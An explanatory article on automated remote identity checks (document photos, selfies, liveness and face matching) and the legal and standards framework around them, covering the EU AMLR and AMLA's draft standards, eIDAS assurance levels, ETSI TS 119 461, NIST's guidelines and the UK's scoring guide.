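# Automated decisions in identity verification: the legal duties and how they are built into the checks

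## How does a remote identity check reach its verdict?

Identity verification means checking that a person is the holder of the identity they claim. This used to happen mostly in person, with a clerk comparing a passport to the person who presented it. Banks, online platforms and public bodies now do much of it remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document with a phone and takes a picture or short video of their own face, and software tests both. Technical standards use the term "identity proofing" for identity verification at enrolment, when a person first becomes a customer or user.

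An expert group wrote in the European Commission's *Report on existing remote on-boarding solutions in the banking sector* (2019) that the EU lacked an interconnected network of electronic identities for public and private services, but that banks could instead buy technology that captured images of a document and a face. The group sorted the banks' methods into seven typical journeys. Some included a branch visit or a video call, and others relied on a national electronic identity. In the journey that uses a document and a selfie, software can do nearly all of the judging.

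### The parties and their questions

The applicant is the person who wants an account, a service or a benefit. The verification provider is the company whose software checks the document and the face and returns a verdict. The relying firm is the bank, platform or public body that uses the verdict to admit or refuse the applicant. A supervisor, such as a financial regulator or a data protection authority, does not take part in individual checks but can ask the firm afterwards how it ran them. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, published a standard for identity proofing in February 2025 that treats the specialist provider as a subcontractor, free to serve many firms. One provider's default settings can therefore affect whom many firms admit.

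A check has to establish that the evidence is genuine and that the applicant is the person it describes. A stolen passport passes every test of authenticity, so only a comparison with the person presenting it can expose the theft. ETSI therefore separates these tasks in its five stages: initiation, collection, "validation" of the evidence, "binding to applicant" and issuing of the result. *Identity Proofing Overview*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three steps: resolution (identifying the one person the applicant claims to be), validation (checking that the document and its data are sound) and verification (checking that the document belongs to the applicant).

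### From the camera to the scores

A remote identity check starts with capturing an image of the document. While the applicant is still holding the card, software checks that the text is legible and warns if the document has expired, according to *Verification checks*, documentation from Stripe, a payments company that also sells identity checks. All later steps depend on this image, so a blurred or cropped one can end the process before any test of authenticity has produced a result.

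Software then compares the image with what a genuine document of that type and country should look like. Entrust's *Document report*, a provider's technical guide, lists separate tests for the layout, the fonts, the expected security features, alterations to the portrait and signs of digital editing. Another test checks whether the camera captured an original document or only a screen or printout. However, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, point out in *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (2025) that states designed identity documents mainly for face-to-face inspection, and that a remote check cannot properly examine many of their security features.

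In data extraction, optical character recognition reads the printed name, date of birth and document number from the picture. The software compares them with what the applicant typed and with the machine-readable zone, the lines of code-like characters on a passport or identity card. Innocent mismatches are common enough that Entrust lets its clients switch on looser name matching, which takes account of middle names, married names and aliases.

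Many documents also carry a chip that a phone can read by near-field communication, the short-range radio used for contactless payment. The issuing authority cryptographically signs the chip's data, so the software can detect any changes, and a further test can show whether the chip is a copy. Entrust considers this so much stronger than a photograph that a successful chip reading replaces all the usual visual and consistency tests. ANSSI and BSI also want chip reading to come first wherever possible, but they note that national law restricts it in some countries.

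Next, a liveness check tests whether the face belongs to a live person who is present, and not to a picture, mask or synthetic video. An impostor can show the camera something false, which is a presentation attack, or bypass the camera and feed false images into the check, which is an injection attack. ETSI treats liveness detection as one part of the defence against presentation attacks, and asks for separate measures against injection.

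If the face seems live, software compares it with the portrait from the document or chip. It reduces each image to a set of numerical features and computes how similar the two sets are. This is one-to-one verification, since it compares the face only with the portrait the applicant supplied.

Some providers also run one-to-many identification, which searches a database of stored faces to find out whether the new applicant has already enrolled, perhaps under another name, or appears on a blocklist. Each stored face adds another chance of an accidental match. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* allows at most one false match in 10,000 one-to-one comparisons and one false hit in 1,000 one-to-many searches. At the limit for searches, 100,000 honest new applicants would produce about 100 false hits. Providers that follow the guidelines must have a person review a hit before they decline an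 enrolment because of it. Commercial products do not always require this review first. Stripe's *Review tools* describes a blocklist of selfies that automatically marks a matching applicant as "unverified", although the relying firm can overturn the result afterwards.

Database lookups compare the data extracted from the document with outside records. The provider may query the issuing authority, a register of addresses or a list of stolen documents, and NIST requires a check of death records. Lookups against sanctions lists, which name people with whom the law forbids dealings, show whether the firm may deal with the applicant but don't verify the applicant's identity. Lookups against lists of politically exposed persons, meaning holders of prominent public office and those close to them, don't verify identity either. An applicant with a common name can match a stranger on either kind of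 list.

Fraud signals are circumstantial, so an applicant can trigger one even with a real passport and their own face. NIST suggests checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long the phone account has existed, whether the postal address is a known virtual mailbox, and how many attempts have come from the same place in a short time. Stripe's *Insights* includes a signal for identities that resemble one with a history of high-risk activity with other Stripe customers.

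### From scores to an outcome

Many of these steps yield a score. A face comparison might return 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and somebody has to set a threshold, the score at which the software starts to count the two faces as a match. OneSpan's *Detailed Verification Report* (2025) gives the relying firm both the score and the threshold, so the firm can see whether an applicant failed narrowly or by a wide margin.

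Providers combine the separate results in different ways. Entrust uses a tree of rules. A document report is "clear" only if all the tests pass. Otherwise, the label depends on the type of failure: "suspected" for signs of fraud, "caution" for failures that do not necessarily point to fraud, such as a name that does not match, and "rejected" where the software could not process the document further, often because of a bad photograph. Data Zoo, another provider, adds the results up. According to its *Overall Status of Verification*, the combined result must reach a "trust score" threshold configured for the client's account, although a watchlist alert counts as a failure. *Zero-to-One IDV* (Vaidya and Awasthi, 2025), a conceptual model by two authors at Google, combines fixed rules for common situations with machine-learned risk estimates. The rules, thresholds and routing together make up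 the decision logic.

Every method leads to one of four outcomes: accept, retry, refer to a human, or refuse. Veriff's *Verification session decisions* lists a status for each (approved, resubmission requested, review and declined) and two more for sessions that expire or that the applicant abandons.

Referral to a person usually happens when the software's result is too uncertain. Entrust, for example, sends such documents to its own analysts. If they cannot tell either, Entrust states this in its report, and the client chooses whether to ignore the problem, review the case or ask for another document.

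When a check ends in a retry or a refusal, the provider records a reason code that names the check that produced the result. Veriff's *Granular reason codes* lists suspected tampering among the reasons to decline, but also "Registry did not respond" and "System processing failure", which are not evidence against the applicant. An expired document appears among both the reasons to decline and the reasons to ask for another attempt. Veriff can configure the codes for each client, so two firms that use it may respond differently to the same expired card.

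The verdict is an opinion about identity, and the relying firm decides whether to open the account. ETSI's standard does not cover how the result is later used, and NIST likewise excludes the question of whether a person is entitled to a benefit or service. Entrust's guide only suggests actions. If a photo of a photo is suspected, for example, the client might ignore the warning, send the case to a reviewer or request a different document. Stripe lets the firm replace the verdict by hand. A firm can also connect the verdict directly to its sign-up process, so that "declined" closes the application without human review. It is then a question of data-protection law whose decision that was.

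### Two ways of being wrong

Stripe's *Additional verifications* states that automated verification is probabilistic and that valid users may fail it. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine applicants the check refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors it admits. ETSI defines both rates for the biometric comparison, but a firm can calculate them for the whole check, including the document tests.

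For any one system, moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people apply and 2,000 of them are impostors.

| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 3% | 8% |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 1% |
| Genuine people refused (of 98,000) | 2,940 | 7,840 |
| Impostors refused (of 2,000) | 1,900 | 1,980 |
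| Impostors admitted | 100 | 20 |
| Genuine share of all refusals | about 61% | about 80% |

Even at the looser setting, where the check stops 95% of impostors, most of the people it refuses are genuine. Genuine applicants so outnumber impostors that the 3% wrongly refused are more numerous than the impostors stopped. Tightening the threshold stops 80 more impostors but refuses 4,900 more genuine people, or about sixty for each additional impostor stopped. If 20,000 of the 100,000 applicants had been impostors, the looser check would have refused 2,400 genuine people and 19,000 impostors, and only about 11% of the refusals would have been mistakes. A firm therefore cannot tell from the provider's error rates alone how likely a refusal is to be a mistake. It also needs an estimate of how many applicants are impostors, which it seldom knows with any precision.

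A false rejection rate of 8% is plausible, since NIST accepts up to 10% for automated document tests alone, before any face comparison.

Retries and human review reduce the number of genuine people refused, but retries also admit more impostors. If everyone in the example got a second attempt at the looser setting, and the attempts were independent, the check would finally refuse only about 88 genuine people, but it would admit about 195 impostors instead of 100. Real attempts are not independent, because a worn card or an old portrait tends to fail again for the same reason, so the gain for genuine applicants would be smaller. Providers cap the number of attempts, and Veriff has a code for applicants who exceed the limit.

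To use human review, a firm sets two thresholds. It accepts applicants who score above the upper one, refuses those who score below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. How much this helps depends on whether genuine applicants who would otherwise fail score between the two thresholds, and on what the reviewer can see that the software could not.

Three bodies of law affect the verdict. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and certain other businesses to identify their customers. The EU's eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and trust services, along with related technical standards, governs how far an electronic proof of identity can be trusted. Data-protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits which decisions a firm may leave entirely to a machine and what it may withhold from a person it refuses.

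## What does anti-money-laundering law require the check to establish?

The duty to identify customers is meant to stop criminals from moving money through accounts in false or borrowed names. Anti-money-laundering law calls the businesses with this duty obliged entities. They include banks, payment firms, crypto-asset service providers, estate agents, notaries and gambling operators. Their duties currently come from national laws that implement an EU directive. From 10 July 2027, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, the EU anti-money-laundering regulation (AMLR), will apply directly in every member state.

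Article 20 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR) lists nine measures that make up customer due diligence (CDD). Identifying the customer and verifying their identity is only one of them. The firm must also find out who ultimately owns or controls a customer that is a company, check for sanctions and political exposure, understand what the customer wants the account for, and monitor how they use it. An applicant can therefore pass the identity check and still fail CDD.

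A firm must carry out the check whenever it starts a business relationship, such as opening a bank account. It must also do so for one-off transactions from €10,000, or from €1,000 for transfers of funds and crypto-assets and €2,000 for gambling. Below those limits, it must still carry out the check if it suspects money laundering. The duty also applies if the firm doubts the identification data it already holds, or doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer, as when a criminal has taken over an account.

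### The data and where they come from

The AMLR separates identification, which means collecting data about the customer, from verification, which means testing them against evidence. Article 22 sets the minimum data for a natural person:

- all names and surnames;
- place and full date of birth;
- all nationalities, or the person's status as stateless, a refugee or a beneficiary of subsidiary protection (a status for people who do not qualify as refugees but would face serious harm if returned), and any national identification number;
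- the usual place of residence and, where available, the tax identification number. People who live legally in the EU without a fixed address can give a postal address at which the firm can reach them.

A passport covers only part of this list. Most passports have no home address or tax number, and each shows one nationality even if the holder has more than one. The document-and-selfie check therefore leaves gaps that the firm has to fill from the applicant's own statements, a register or another source.

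Article 22(6) lets a firm verify identity in either of two ways. It can obtain an identity document, passport or equivalent and, where relevant, information from reliable and independent sources. Or it can use electronic identification that meets the eIDAS Regulation's requirements for the assurance levels "substantial" or "high", together with relevant qualified trust services. Assurance levels grade how much confidence an electronic identity deserves, and qualified trust services are services such as electronic signatures from providers that a national authority has approved. Article 22 does not mention selfies or face comparison and sets no error rate, but under Article 20(4) the firm must be able to show its supervisor that its measures are appropriate to the risks.

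Most firms hire a verification provider for the technical work. Article 18 permits this once the firm has notified its supervisor, but the firm remains fully liable for whatever the provider does or omits. The firm must also be able to show that it understands the rationale behind the provider's work, which is hard if it receives only a verdict and a reason code. The firm itself must decide whether to enter into a business relationship and what the customer's risk profile is. Article 18 leaves open whether a firm has decided anything when its sign-up system automatically acts on each verdict. Article 76 sets separate conditions for automated decisions.

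### How risk changes the depth of the check

Firms must decide how much customer due diligence to do by analysing each customer and business relationship individually. Article 33 allows simplified due diligence for low-risk customers. The firm may verify identity up to 60 days after the relationship begins, if it controls what the customer can do in the meantime. It may also ask less about the purpose of the account and collect less than the standard list of identity data, down to a minimum that the technical standards set.

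Article 34 requires enhanced due diligence when the risk is higher. A firm might ask where the customer's money comes from, seek a senior manager's approval or monitor the account more closely. It might also require the first payment to come from an account in the customer's name at a bank subject to equally strict rules, which further tests identity because that bank has already checked the person. The firm must update its information on high-risk customers at least once a year, and on everyone else at least every five years.

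Neither article deals with how closely a face must match a portrait. Risk mostly affects when the firm verifies, what else it asks and how often it looks again. However, the result of the identity check can affect the level of due diligence, because a firm may not use simplified due diligence if it doubts the information the customer gave or finds inconsistencies in it. An applicant who types a married name when the passport shows a maiden name could therefore lose the lighter treatment, even if they present a low risk.

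### When the firm cannot complete the check

Article 21 provides that a firm that cannot carry out CDD "shall refrain from carrying out a transaction or establishing a business relationship". If the person is already a customer, the firm must end the relationship. It must also consider reporting the case to the financial intelligence unit, the national authority that receives reports of suspicious transactions. It only has to consider doing so, and a check that failed because of a blurred photograph gives little cause for suspicion.

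Article 21 applies when a firm is unable to complete CDD, not whenever an automated check fails. An applicant whose selfie fails might still be able to visit a branch, send a certified copy or log in with a national electronic identity. If any of these works, the firm can complete CDD and has no duty to refuse. But Article 21 sets no minimum number of routes that a firm must offer before it counts as unable. With the same applicant, a bank that offers only a selfie check will therefore reach that point sooner than one with branches.

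Instead of refusing an applicant, a bank can also use Article 23(3) to open an account before verification is complete, if safeguards prevent any transactions until then. This could give a genuine applicant time to find a better document.

The AMLR treats admitting an impostor very differently from refusing a genuine applicant. A firm that admits an impostor has an account holder it has not identified, and must defend its checks to the supervisor. It may succeed, because the duty is to take appropriate measures and a good forgery can defeat a sound check. If its defence fails, it faces sanctions. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has also drafted standards on fines and other penalties. A firm that refuses a genuine applicant breaks no rule in Article 21 as long as it records the decision and its justification. Article 21(3) expressly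 extends the duty to keep records to refusals, so a mistaken refusal is usually compliant if properly recorded, and even a correct refusal is non-compliant without a record.

In the invented example of 100,000 applicants, the tighter threshold stops 80 more impostors, so a compliance officer who looks only at the AMLR has reason to choose it. It also turns away 4,900 more genuine people. The firm's commercial staff will care about losing them, but less if they would keep small balances and bring in little revenue.

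By 10 July 2027, AMLA and the European Banking Authority (EBA) must issue joint guidelines on how banks can comply with both anti-money-laundering rules and Directive 2014/92/EU, which gives people legally resident in the EU a right to a basic payment account. The guidelines must cover the customers most affected by "de-risking", the practice of refusing whole categories of people to avoid the risk they might bring. The right to a basic account does not apply, however, if opening the account would breach anti-money-laundering law. A wrongly refused person will usually have to rely on data-protection or equality law instead.

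### From the EBA's guidelines to AMLA's standards

The AMLR leaves much of the detail to regulatory technical standards, which are binding rules that an EU authority drafts and the European Commission adopts. Article 28 requires AMLA to draft the standards on CDD.

Their predecessors for remote checks are the guidelines on remote customer onboarding that the EBA published in November 2022 for banks and other financial institutions. Under the guidelines, a firm should assess an onboarding system before launch, test it against impersonation and keep monitoring it afterwards. Checks without an employee present should include a liveness check and use reliable algorithms to compare the face with the document. The guidelines do not require a firm to try electronic identification before it accepts a document and a selfie.

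The Commission asked the EBA on 12 March 2024 to prepare the new standards because AMLA was not yet operating. The EBA's 2025 draft put electronic identification first for remote customers. The EBA also asked whether document-based remote solutions gave the same protection against identity fraud, and whether firms should use them only until eIDAS-compliant ones became available. It received 170 written responses to its consultation and delivered an amended draft on 30 October 2025. AMLA then reworked the draft for businesses outside finance, which the EBA had not focused on, and consulted on its own version from 9 February to 8 May 2026.

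### What the draft asks of a remote check

*Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU financial rules, gives the wording of the February consultation draft. For a remote customer, firms "shall use" electronic identification at level "substantial" or "high", or a relevant qualified trust service. The firm may obtain an identity document through a remote solution only if the preferred route "is not available, or cannot reasonably be expected to be provided". A document-and-selfie check is a remote solution, so it is a fallback under this draft.

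The fallback must meet several conditions:

- Controls must ensure that the person presenting the document is the person in its picture.
- The firm must protect the integrity and confidentiality of the communication.
- Images, video, sound and data must be readable and good enough to make the person "unambiguously recognisable".
- The process must stop if the firm detects technical shortcomings or an unexpected loss of connection, or has any doubts about the person's identity.
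- The firm must use valid, up-to-date documents and data, and must keep time-stamped copies, stored securely and in a form that allows someone to verify the case again later.

These conditions are hard to apply to software that works in probabilities. A face comparison produces a score, such as 0.83, that always leaves some doubt, so a firm that took "any doubts" literally could never accept an applicant. The workable reading is that the process must stop when doubt exceeds a level the firm has chosen and can defend, but Article 7 does not set that level. The EBA's guidelines mention liveness checks by name and Article 7 does not. Even so, a firm would struggle to "ensure" that the right person is present without a liveness check.

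Stopping the remote process under Article 7 does not amount to refusing the customer, because the firm may still be able to verify the person in another way. Under the rule on records, the firm has to keep the images as well as the score, because a supervisor, or a human reviewer handling a complaint, could not reassess the case from the score alone.

Finally, the firm must be able to show the authorities that its remote solution complies, and to justify why it could not verify the customer by the means in Article 22(6). Those means include identity documents as well as electronic identification, but AMLA presumably means only the latter. The singular "the customer" suggests that the firm needs a reason for each case. It could have one if, for instance, the applicant's country issues no suitable electronic identity, but it is much less clear that an applicant's preference for a selfie would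 be enough. HSF Kramer points out that the EBA's draft did not contain this duty to justify, and that AMLA's draft leaves the tests of availability and reasonable expectation unclear.

The February draft in Springlex's *Article 32 Electronic identification means and relevant qualified trust services* also sets requirements for electronic identification, the preferred route. It refers to an annex of attributes that an electronic identity must carry for standard and enhanced due diligence, and allows a shorter set for simplified due diligence. A secure login that confirms only a name and a date of birth would not necessarily be enough.

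### People without standard documents

Firms that use the document route may accept an "equivalent" to a passport or identity card. Springlex's *Article 6 Documents for the verification of identity* (2026) gives the February draft's two sets of conditions for doing so. The relaxed set applies when a person has a legitimate reason for not having a standard document, such as being stateless or having refugee or subsidiary protection status.

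| The document must have | Ordinary equivalent | Relaxed equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A state or public authority as issuer | Yes | Yes |
| All names and surnames | Yes | Yes |
| Date of birth | Yes | Yes |
| Facial image | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry date and document number | Yes | No |
| Holder's signature | Yes | No |
| Security features | Yes | No |

The words "such as" leave room for other legitimate reasons. The draft's preamble, in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, mentions homeless people, people without a residence permit whom the state cannot return, and children who have no passport of their own. Article 22's list of data still applies to all of them, but the draft lets the firm obtain missing information through "other credible means". The stated aim is to limit financial exclusion.

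The relaxation may help less online than in a branch. The firm must still take reasonable steps to ensure that the document is authentic, and automated tests have little to compare when a document has no security features and comes from an office that issues few such documents. The draft permits the firm to accept it, but a provider's default settings may well reject it or classify it as unsupported. The applicant then depends on the firm having another way to verify their identity.

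### The banks' objections and the final draft

The European Banking Federation (EBF), the main trade association of European banks, answered AMLA's consultation on 7 May 2026. EBF (2026) argued that Article 7 creates a de facto hierarchy stricter than the AMLR itself, and asked AMLA to drop or clarify the duty to justify the fallback. The argument is serious because Article 22(6) puts documents and electronic identification side by side, and technical standards are supposed to add detail to a regulation without changing its legislators' choices. In AMLA's favour, Article 28 requires the standards to take account of the channels through which firms deal with customers, and documents that states designed for inspection by hand are riskier to check remotely. That would support stricter safeguards for remote document checks, but it is more doubtful that it supports placing them second.

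In a summary of its position, the EBF also asked for more flexibility on place of birth and multiple nationalities, and asked that firms not have to re-verify people whose identity they have already properly established. AMLA has limited room to change which data firms must collect, because the AMLR itself requires place of birth and nationalities, but it can influence how much evidence a firm needs for each.

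AMLA published its final report, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1)* (2026), on 30 September 2026, almost three months after the deadline in Article 28. It had received 325 responses and held a hearing with more than 1,600 participants. Its general answer to critics is that it aimed to simplify by not repeating the AMLR, keeping options open for firms and changing the EBA's text only where it saw good reason. It also says it refined the draft after the consultation, so the final rules may differ from the February wording of Articles 6 and 7.

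October's announcements make some parts of the final version clear. It still covers remote verification and electronic identification, according to AMLA (2026). *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) lists alternative digital onboarding methods alongside documents and eIDAS credentials. This suggests that firms can still use a route other than electronic identification, but it doesn't show whether they must still justify doing so. *AMLA-RTS zur Kundensorgfalt* (Mittelstand Cafe, 2026), published on a German business portal, reports changes in the leeway firms have on screening for politically exposed persons, ownership structures and existing customers. These changes don't directly concern the selfie check.

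In October 2026 the draft standards were with the Commission for adoption. They will bind firms only after the Commission adopts them and they are published in the EU's Official Journal, and AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force. In the spring, Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS* (2026) still gave 10 July 2027, the date the AMLR starts to apply, as the expected date for the standards too. To meet that date with a six-month delay, the standards would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027, and the European Parliament and the Council can first object to the text. The standards will therefore probably apply later than the AMLR. If so, firms will for a time have to follow Article 22, which lets them choose freely between documents and electronic identification, without the more detailed rules that rank the two.

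Mondaq reports that AMLA does not expect firms to have updated every existing customer's file by July 2027. Firms can start with high-risk customers and update the others within the periods that the AMLR allows.

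## How do digital-identity standards define a pass?

Article 22(6) AMLR lets a firm rely on electronic identification at the assurance levels "substantial" or "high", but it does not explain how an identity reaches either level. The other permitted route, an identity document, has no required level. Governments and standards bodies have had to turn a vague aim, enough confidence that applicants are who they claim to be, into conditions that an auditor can test. Their conditions differ, so the same passport and face can pass under one standard and fail under another.

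### What the eIDAS levels demand at enrolment

The eIDAS Regulation defines three assurance levels by how far they should reduce the risk that someone misuses or alters an identity. Level "low" should decrease the risk, "substantial" should decrease it substantially, and "high" should prevent it. These definitions are too general to audit against on their own, so in 2015 the Commission added Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502, whose annex lists the requirements for each level.

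Some duties at enrolment are the same at every level. The scheme must make the applicant aware of the terms of use and of recommended security precautions, and it must collect the relevant identity data. The levels differ in how hard the scheme has to look at the evidence and the person. The main route at each level is:

| Level | The evidence | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The scheme may assume that the applicant holds evidence the member state recognises, and that it is genuine | An authoritative source knows that the identity exists, and the scheme may assume that it is the applicant's |
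| Substantial | The scheme verifies that the applicant holds the evidence, and checks that it is genuine or that an authoritative source knows of it | The scheme takes steps to minimise the risk of a false claim, for example with a stolen document |
| High | The evidence includes a photo or biometric data, and an authoritative source confirms that it is valid | The scheme compares a physical characteristic of the applicant with an authoritative source |

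At the two upper levels, a scheme can also rely on an equivalent check that another body has already made, or on an existing electronic identity of a sufficient level. An applicant with no photo document can still reach "high" if the scheme puts them through the country's procedure for issuing one.

Only "high" expressly requires comparing a person's physical features, so "substantial" does not formally require a selfie, though a selfie is an obvious way to catch someone using a stolen document. The annex sets no error rates and does not mention liveness checks, so the member state that runs or recognises the scheme, and the other states that review it, must judge whether a remote face comparison is good enough for "high". For the EU wallet, a separate regulation on EUR-Lex lets people reach "high" by combining an identity at level "substantial" with extra remote steps.

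### ETSI's mandatory controls

ETSI has filled in much of what the annex leaves open. Its *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (TS 119 461, 2025) applies to trust service providers, such as companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures. It does not cover opening a bank account, although ETSI notes that the text could have wider uses. A bank might choose a compliant provider as evidence to its supervisor that the bank's measures are sound.

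Version 2 has two levels of identity proofing: Baseline, which aims at a substantial level of confidence, and Extended, which aims at a high one. For Baseline, a provider's risk assessment must consider at least a "skilled" attacker with significant resources and opportunity. For Extended, the attacker is "highly skilled", and the definition is otherwise the same. The levels differ more clearly in the methods and laboratory tests that ETSI specifies for each.

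ETSI wrote Baseline for qualified certificates under the original eIDAS Regulation. It wrote Extended for qualified certificates under the amended Regulation and for qualified attestations, which are certified statements of a person's attributes. Providers that already had qualified status could keep using the old rules until May 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes an adapted form of ETSI's text the reference standard for these services and applies from 19 August 2027.

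An applicant can reach either level in person, under the same requirements. An existing electronic identity at eIDAS level "substantial" gives Baseline, and one at "high" gives Extended. The remote document checks are more complicated:

| Remote check | Who examines the document | Who compares the face | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video call, staff only | Staff | Staff | Baseline |
| Video call, staff and software | Software for a chip; both for a printed document | Staff, with or without software | Extended |
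| No call, staff review afterwards | Staff | Staff | Baseline |
| No call, staff and software | Software for a chip; both for a printed document | Both, or software with staff as a fallback | Extended |
| No call, software only | Software, from a chip | Software | Extended |

Under ETSI's rules, a remote document check can be fully automated only if the software reads the document's signed digital data, usually from a chip, and then matches the face. A photograph of the passport's printed page and a selfie, with no human involved, reach neither Baseline nor Extended. Software that reads a chip can reach Extended without human involvement, while staff who examine a printed document on their own in a remote check can reach only Baseline. Some countries restrict the choice further through national rules on human operators or physical presence.

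Printed documents have extra requirements. The applicant must hold the document in front of the camera while the software records a video, because a still photo is not enough. The check must cover at least three security features, at least two of them optically variable, like a hologram that changes with the viewing angle. ETSI points out that even a genuine document therefore cannot be used remotely if it has fewer than two such features.

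When checking a face, the provider must record a video and use methods that detect presentation attacks, injected video and deepfakes. ETSI wants accredited laboratories to test the defences against presentation attacks and injected video before the end of 2026 and at least every two years after that. The injection tests follow the European specification TS 18099, at level "substantial" for Baseline and "high" for Extended. ETSI recommends but does not require a test for morphed portraits, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport.

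No outside laboratory has to test the face comparison itself. The provider sets its own goals for false acceptance and false rejection, which must at least match the industry's best practice, and tests the software against them. ETSI requires the results to meet the goal for false acceptance ("shall") but only recommends that they meet the goal for false rejection ("should"), so a provider that refuses more genuine people than it planned can still comply. The same distinction applies to the liveness check. ETSI explains in a note that false rejection affects user-friendliness, which can indirectly affect security.

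How the provider combines staff and software can also affect whether a genuine applicant passes. Suppose someone's passport portrait is nine years old, the software finds no match, and a trained officer is sure it shows the applicant. If the officer and the software work in parallel, the provider must abort the process because they disagree. If the officer steps in only when the software's result is unclear, the officer's view can settle the case. ETSI accepts both arrangements for Extended.

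The logs must let someone search for a case, retrieve it and verify the result again. They must identify the documents used and the time of completion. The provider must keep them confidential and tamper-proof, and delete them when the retention period ends. ETSI leaves it to the applicable law whether to keep evidence of failed checks. It also lets the provider tell the applicant only that the process failed, if the process description specifies this. A bank that adopts the standard still needs fuller records, because Article 21(3) AMLR requires it to record refusals.

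### NIST's error limits

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover people who use US government systems over a network, including members of the public. Like eIDAS, the guidelines set three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3. At IAL1, the agency or its provider validates basic identity data and links it to the applicant. IAL2 requires stronger evidence and more rigorous checks. IAL3 adds an on-site session with a trained staff member, who also collects a biometric sample.

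Face matching is optional at IAL1, and NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* lists "minimizing the rejection of legitimate users" among that level's aims. IAL2 also has a route without automated face matching, in which the applicant might instead enter a code sent to a validated address.

If a provider matches faces, NIST limits false rejections as well as false matches. The software may wrongly reject no more than one in 100 genuine people. Unlike ETSI, NIST makes this limit an obligation.

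The guidelines also let a provider use trusted referees for people who cannot pass the standard process. These are staff trained to make risk-based decisions about applicants who lack the usual documents, perhaps because of homelessness or a natural disaster. Someone who knows the applicant, called an applicant reference, can vouch for their identity or circumstances. Organisations must offer a complaints process that is easy to find and allows complaints to be tracked, and they must review the evidence impartially. If software helps to settle complaints, human staff must be available to override it.

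An agency can depart from the standard controls for a level if it assesses the risk, documents the decision and puts compensating measures in place. Two IAL2 services may therefore run somewhat different checks.

### A passport and a selfie under the UK guide

Good Practice Guide 45 is the UK government's method for grading identity checks. The scores below come from *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026), from the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA). The final release, *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), followed on 9 June and takes effect with version 1.0 of the UK trust framework, the rulebook under which digital verification services are certified.

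The guide has five checks. Each is scored up to 4, except identity fraud, which is scored up to 3. A combination of minimum scores is called an "identity profile", and each profile belongs to one of four levels of confidence: low, medium, high or very high.

- **Strength: 4.** This check asks how good the evidence is in principle. A UK passport holds biometric data under cryptographic protection, and the passport office compared the holder with an image before issuing it.
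- **Validity: 2.** Software compares the visible security features with official templates and confirms that the passport has not expired. The applicant must take the picture during the check, since the guide does not allow the upload of an older one.
- **Activity history: no score.** This check looks for traces of the identity over time, such as bank or travel records. The profile for this combination does not need it, because the passport office has already established that the person exists.
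- **Identity fraud: 1.** The firm asks an authoritative source whether criminals have stolen the identity's details and whether it might be synthetic, meaning made up.
- **Verification: 2.** Software matches the selfie with the passport portrait, performs a liveness test and looks for replayed or injected images.

These scores exactly meet profile M1A, which gives medium confidence. If any of the four were one point lower, they would fall short of the profile. The guide does not allow scores to be added together, so a strong passport cannot make up for a weak face match.

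The easiest score to overlook is the one for identity fraud, because the applicant never sees that check. If the firm leaves it out, the same passport and selfie reach only low confidence:

| What the firm has done | Strength | Validity | Fraud | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a UK passport, fraud check, selfie | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Medium (M1A) |
| The same without the fraud check | 4 | 2 | – | 2 | Low (L1B) |
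| The same with a passport that has no biometric chip | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Low (L1A or L1B) |
| The same with no successful face match or other verification | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | No profile |
| Chip reading and a stronger face check | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | High (H1A) |
| The stronger check without the fraud check | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | Medium (M1C) |
| The stronger check with the fullest fraud check | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Very high (V1A) |

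For the stronger face check, an accredited laboratory must test the system independently, the matching algorithm must have performed well on a recognised benchmark such as NIST's, and the software must have more than one way to confirm that the person is real. At score 2, the provider may test the system itself.

The third row shows how an applicant can drop a level through no fault of their own. OfDIA gives the South African passport as an example of one that scores 3 for strength. To get its holder back to medium, the firm could look for some activity history and do a fuller fraud check, which includes checking whether an organisation such as an electoral registration office knows the person. Someone who has just arrived in the country may not appear in any of those records, and the firm cannot read the chip if the passport has none.

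When the fraud database returns a worrying result, the firm must improve its verification check, though the result alone does not lead to refusal. One way the guide allows is to lower the false match rate by raising the threshold for the face match. If a criminal has stolen somebody's data, this makes sense as a defence, because the thief is more likely to turn up with that identity. But the real owner may also face a stricter selfie test than everyone else, with a greater risk of failing it.

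I find the last row of the table harder to accept.

OfDIA says very high confidence protects against impostors who try to look like the person whose identity they are claiming, for example by wearing a mask. But profile V1A requires the same face check as H1A and adds only more database lookups. The lookups can reveal that a criminal may be using the identity, but they add no further check of the face in front of the camera.

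### What the standards leave open

A photograph of a passport's printed page and a selfie, checked entirely by software, can earn medium confidence in the UK without reaching either of ETSI's levels. A firm that relies on a provider's report that an applicant is "verified" therefore needs to know which standard and level the provider used.

Scoring gives a firm the most freedom. The UK guide has 32 profiles, and a person with no passport can reach medium confidence with three weaker pieces of evidence, such as a birth certificate and proof of an energy account, if the other checks score well enough. But the points depend mostly on the kind of check, not how well it works. OfDIA asks that the numbers of false matches and false non-matches be appropriate to the firm's security and usability needs, so a system that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine faces and one that rejects 8% could both score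 2.

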